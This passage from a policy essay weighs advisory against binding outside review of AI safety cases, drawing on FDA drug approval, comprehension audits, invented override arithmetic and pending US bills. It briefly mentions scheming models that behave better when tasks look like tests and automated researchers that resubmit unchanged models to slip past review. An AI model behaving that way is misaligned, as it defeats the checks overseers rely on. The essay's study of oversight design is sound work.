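That is not very reassuring about agents that perform millions of tasks. It also depends on the tests resembling real use and on the model behaving no better when a task looks like a test.

After accelerated approval, a confirmatory trial can show whether the FDA was wrong, and doctors can stop the drug if a patient does badly. A company that wrongly trusts a scheming model might find out only after the model has done serious harm. Companies can learn something from weaker models and from limited use, but the more capable the model, the less they can safely learn by trying it.

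A drug also remains the same molecule after approval, but companies and customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, so a verdict on the original may not apply to what people use. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, list an unchanging product among several conditions that make drug approval workable and that advanced AI did not yet meet. They do not think the obstacles are permanent. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, for instance, and the training needs so much computing power that a regulator could probably detect it.

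AI development is also much faster than drug development. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, while an AI model may last only 10 to 15 months. This exaggerates the problem, because the drug figure includes discovery and years of trials. The FDA's own review is a fairer comparison, with a goal of ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. But even six months would be 40 to 60 per cent of such a model's life, so a review of AI research would have to be several times faster.

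Aducanumab failed commercially because Medicare and hospitals could refuse it. The AI Now Institute, a research group that held a meeting of experts on the FDA and AI, calls doctors and insurers an important second line of defence and says AI has nothing as developed.

### The case for advisory review

Outside review of alignment research is so rare that even advisory review would be a large improvement. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but the true share of papers citing any such check is unlikely to be above 28 per cent. An advisory panel that published its members' names, votes and reasons would let other researchers check its reasoning and let the public see when a company went ahead against its advice.

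Advisory review could also start soon, because companies can agree to it without a new law. Binding review has met political resistance. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser, said the administration might require new AI models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). But the order Trump signed on 2 June disclaims any power to require a licence for an AI model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reports that the presidential adviser David Sacks worried that even voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory.

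A veto also gives people a reason to capture the reviewer who holds it, and the US government has shown how that might look. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. Sexton (2026), of the think tank Third Way, points out in *Check Before Launch* that no systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 more dangerous than its rivals, and that officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton also asks whether OpenAI would have received the same treatment. For similar reasons, Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Someone who captured an advisory panel could mislead people, but could not use it to shut down a competitor.

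The critics of an "FDA for AI" add that regulators err towards delay. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after Europe had it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The critics cite estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. Officials get the blame when an approved drug hurts someone, but seldom when patients die waiting. The critics also expect approval rules to favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, and they doubt that a licensing requirement for software that produces speech would survive a First Amendment challenge.

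The point about blame is good and would apply to a binding panel as much as to an agency. But the critics are mostly discussing the release of useful products to the public. If a panel delayed an internal plan to let AI agents run safety research with less supervision, the lost benefit would be smaller and harder to describe as speech. A company has the opposite bias, toward going ahead, because it collects the profit while the rest of the world would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

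The best reason to keep review advisory for now is that reviewers may often be wrong. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". They discuss a proposal by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, for companies to submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Review would be voluntary at first, then required for release in the United States once it had been shown to work. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want any such body to say that its early findings deserve only provisional confidence. It seems sensible to measure a panel's accuracy before making its decisions binding, but this is possible only if later evidence can show whether the panel was right.

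### The case for binding review

The FDA is a slightly misleading model for purely advisory review, because its panels advise an agency whose decision binds the sponsor. When an AI company overrides an outside reviewer, nobody else can block its product.

Whether review is binding matters most when the company is in a hurry. Pistillo and colleagues describe how human checks become bottlenecks as AI systems speed up the work around them. Suppose a project takes ten days, one of which is for human review. If AI cuts the other nine days to one, the review still takes one day but is now half of the project instead of a tenth. Managers will then be under much more pressure to skip it, especially if a rival is close behind. For now, humans still make the final decision on whether to release a model, so that decision is a natural place for a binding check.

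Binding review can also improve the evidence before anyone reviews it. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and stress that each strengthens the other. A company that needs a regulator's consent will run more tests than it otherwise would, and run them the way the regulator wants. An advisory panel can ask for a better experiment, but the company can choose to accept bad publicity instead of running it.

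The regulator's influence declines once the product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31 per cent). An AI company that promised to fill the gaps in a safety case after release might do no better.

People have proposed binding approval for years. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommended preparing an approval system for the most advanced models. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for one modelled on the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Sexton wants Congress to ban the release of any advanced model that fails a mandatory review. The government body that evaluates models has a budget of only $15 million, and Sexton thinks it would need at least $100 million a year.

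A rule that applies only to public release would miss much of the problem, because companies use their newest models for research before they sell them. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. The act would require independent testing before dangerous systems are "used or deployed", and would ban the most dangerous ones. That wording seems better suited to automated research, though the regulator would also need to know what companies do inside their own data centres.

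### Audits that stop work nobody understands

A check can be binding without requiring reviewers to decide whether the research is correct. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing whether the people responsible for AI-assisted work understand it.

Independent auditors inside the company would choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns. They would read the documents and code, then call in the people responsible at short notice and question them as examiners question a doctoral student. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody fully can, but at least one person would have to give an adequate answer about each important aspect of the design,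 the code and the process.

If they failed, the company would have to pause every release that depended on the work, including internal releases, until they fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole team's authority to release anything. The team could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in force in the meantime, because a company could otherwise use a slow appeal as an override.

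Auditors would sample the work, so the volume of research matters less. If a quarter of contributions would fail, the chance that 17 random audits find at least one failure is

1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 99 per cent.

If only 5 per cent would fail, auditors would need 90 audits to reach the same confidence. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding a single bad safety case.

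There is some evidence that people are paying less attention. In a large sample of open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that by mid-2026 human reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024. The decline was larger for code with signs of AI use. But comments are a crude measure of understanding, and the trend may differ in company research.

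The larger weakness of these audits is that people can understand an argument perfectly and still be wrong. The FDA's neurology office had spent a year working on Biogen's analyses and would surely have passed an audit on them. But an audit would stop a company from relying on arguments that no human can follow, which are the one type of work a panel cannot assess. No company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which a failure would not restrict anything, so even this binding proposal would be advisory at first.

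### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose AI systems produce 100 safety cases, and 20 have a serious flaw. A panel rejects 16 of the flawed cases and 8 of the 80 sound ones. If its verdict is binding, 4 flawed cases pass and the panel blocks 8 sound ones.

Now suppose that the company may override the panel, and does so for a third of the rejections, chosen at random. The number of flawed cases that pass becomes

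4 + 16 ÷ 3 ≈ 9,

and the number of sound cases blocked falls to 8 × ⅔ ≈ 5. The company has made eight overrides, which rescued about three sound cases and let through about five flawed ones.

These results change with the accuracy of the panel and the quality of the overrides.

| Panel and overrides | Flawed cases that pass | Sound cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 |
| Original panel, binding | 4 | 8 |
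| Original panel, random overrides of a third | 9 | 5 |
| Original panel, eight overrides, six of them for sound cases | 6 | 2 |
| Original panel, eight overrides, one of them for a sound case | 11 | 7 |
| Better panel (rejects 19 flawed, 4 sound), binding | 1 | 4 |
| Better panel, random overrides of a third | 7 | 3 |
| Worse panel (rejects 10 flawed, 20 sound), binding | 10 | 20 |
| Worse panel, random overrides of a third | 13 | 13 |

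Overriding a third of rejections at random always gives a result one third of the way from binding review to no review. That result is worse than binding review if the panel is accurate enough to be worth obeying, and worse than no review if it isn't. On these numbers, advisory review can beat binding review only if the person who overrides the panel knows something the panel doesn't.

How much the company must know before it overrides a rejection depends on the stakes. If letting a flawed case through is ten times as bad as blocking a sound one, overrides help only when more than 10 in 11 of them are for sound cases. In the original example, only a third of the rejected cases are sound, so the company would have to be very good at finding them. If the two mistakes are equally bad, more than half of its overrides need to be for sound cases. This is a good reason to treat a research paper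 differently from a decision to deploy a powerful model, since other researchers can correct a flawed paper later and blocking a sound one is a real loss.

A company's overrides may be better than random because it will sometimes have new data, as the FDA did when it approved selinexor without waiting for the trial results its panel wanted to see. But a company gains most from an override when the model is very capable, which is also when a flaw in the safety case does the most damage. The number of flawed cases that pass also depends on how often the company overrides. Of the new drugs that received a negative vote, the FDA approved about 12 per cent within a year, and at that rate about 6 flawed cases would pass instead of 9. There is no comparable figure for AI companies.

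The table also makes the panel look better than it is, because it treats each flaw as a separate mistake. If all 20 flawed cases rest on one false assumption, which the panel has an 80 per cent chance of noticing, the average number that pass is still 4. But there is now an 80 per cent chance that none pass and a 20 per cent chance that all 20 do. A veto would not help if the panel missed the assumption, because it would have no objection to enforce.

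Resubmission is another weakness of binding review. If the 16 rejected flawed cases went unchanged to a fresh panel that also missed a fifth of flaws, about three more would pass. Rewriting a safety case takes an AI system almost no effort, and the automated researchers that resubmitted unchanged models were already doing something similar. A binding panel would need to see a case's full history and require new evidence before reviewing it again.

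### Designs between advice and a veto

The easiest addition to advisory review is a requirement to publish reasons for overriding the panel. The FDA did this at length for aducanumab, which let outsiders find the weak points in its argument. A company could claim that publishing its reasons would reveal trade secrets or dangerous methods, so the panel should see the full version and say publicly whether the published one is fair. The requirement would discourage overrides that are hard to defend, but a company under enough pressure would publish a weak explanation and go ahead.

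Automatic referral would take away the company's choice of whether to consult anyone. The HHS inspector general's suggested triggers for accelerated approvals would mostly apply to AI too, since reviewers can disagree about a safety case and companies can rely on analyses they had not planned. Another trigger could be any safety case in which an AI system made an important judgement that no human had checked. Companies would learn to write safety cases that avoid fixed triggers, so the panel should also pick some cases at random. The main drawback is that the panel would spend time on easy cases, and a small panel of scarce experts has little time to spare.

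A panel also needs some control over the questions it is asked. The aducanumab panel had to vote on the successful trial without considering the failed one. An AI company could similarly ask a panel whether a model passed a set of tests, but not whether the tests were good enough. The panel should at least be able to add a direct question about whether the evidence shows that the model is safe enough for the proposed use. This would take almost no effort, and it is hard to think of a good reason for a company to refuse.

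If the company changes the grounds for its decision, as the FDA did when it switched aducanumab to accelerated approval, it should have to return to the panel. For example, a company might argue that a model cannot cause serious harm, lose the vote, and then argue that its monitoring would catch any harmful act in time. The new argument may be right, but it needs different evidence. A standing panel that already knew the model could probably hear it within days. To limit repeat meetings, the rule could apply only when the new argument would not have answered the panel's original objection.

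A fixed delay after a negative vote comes closest to a veto. A 30-day delay would take up 7 to 10 per cent of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months. In the invented example, it would hold up each of the eight sound cases for a month rather than block it. The delay would give the company time to answer, and directors, customers or the government time to object. It would have to cover internal use as well, or the company could use the model in its own laboratories while it waited.

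But a delay achieves little unless someone can act before it ends. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from two members of Congress, would give the Secretary of Commerce that power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed private verifier with access to unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could issue an emergency order. The bill is pending in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

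The split between an adviser who examines the evidence and an official who can stop the company resembles the FDA's, but the threshold for a referral is very high. METR judged the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports inadequate while agreeing that the risk was low, and such a finding would not meet it. Sexton also objects that nobody would have to decide before release whether to block a model, and that the Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee.

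A better version would automatically pause the most serious decisions after a negative verdict, and let an independent agency lift the pause if it published its reasons. These decisions might include using a much more capable model to do AI research, or reducing human supervision of a model already in use. The agency would not be judging its own product, though it could still be wrong, as the FDA may have been about aducanumab.
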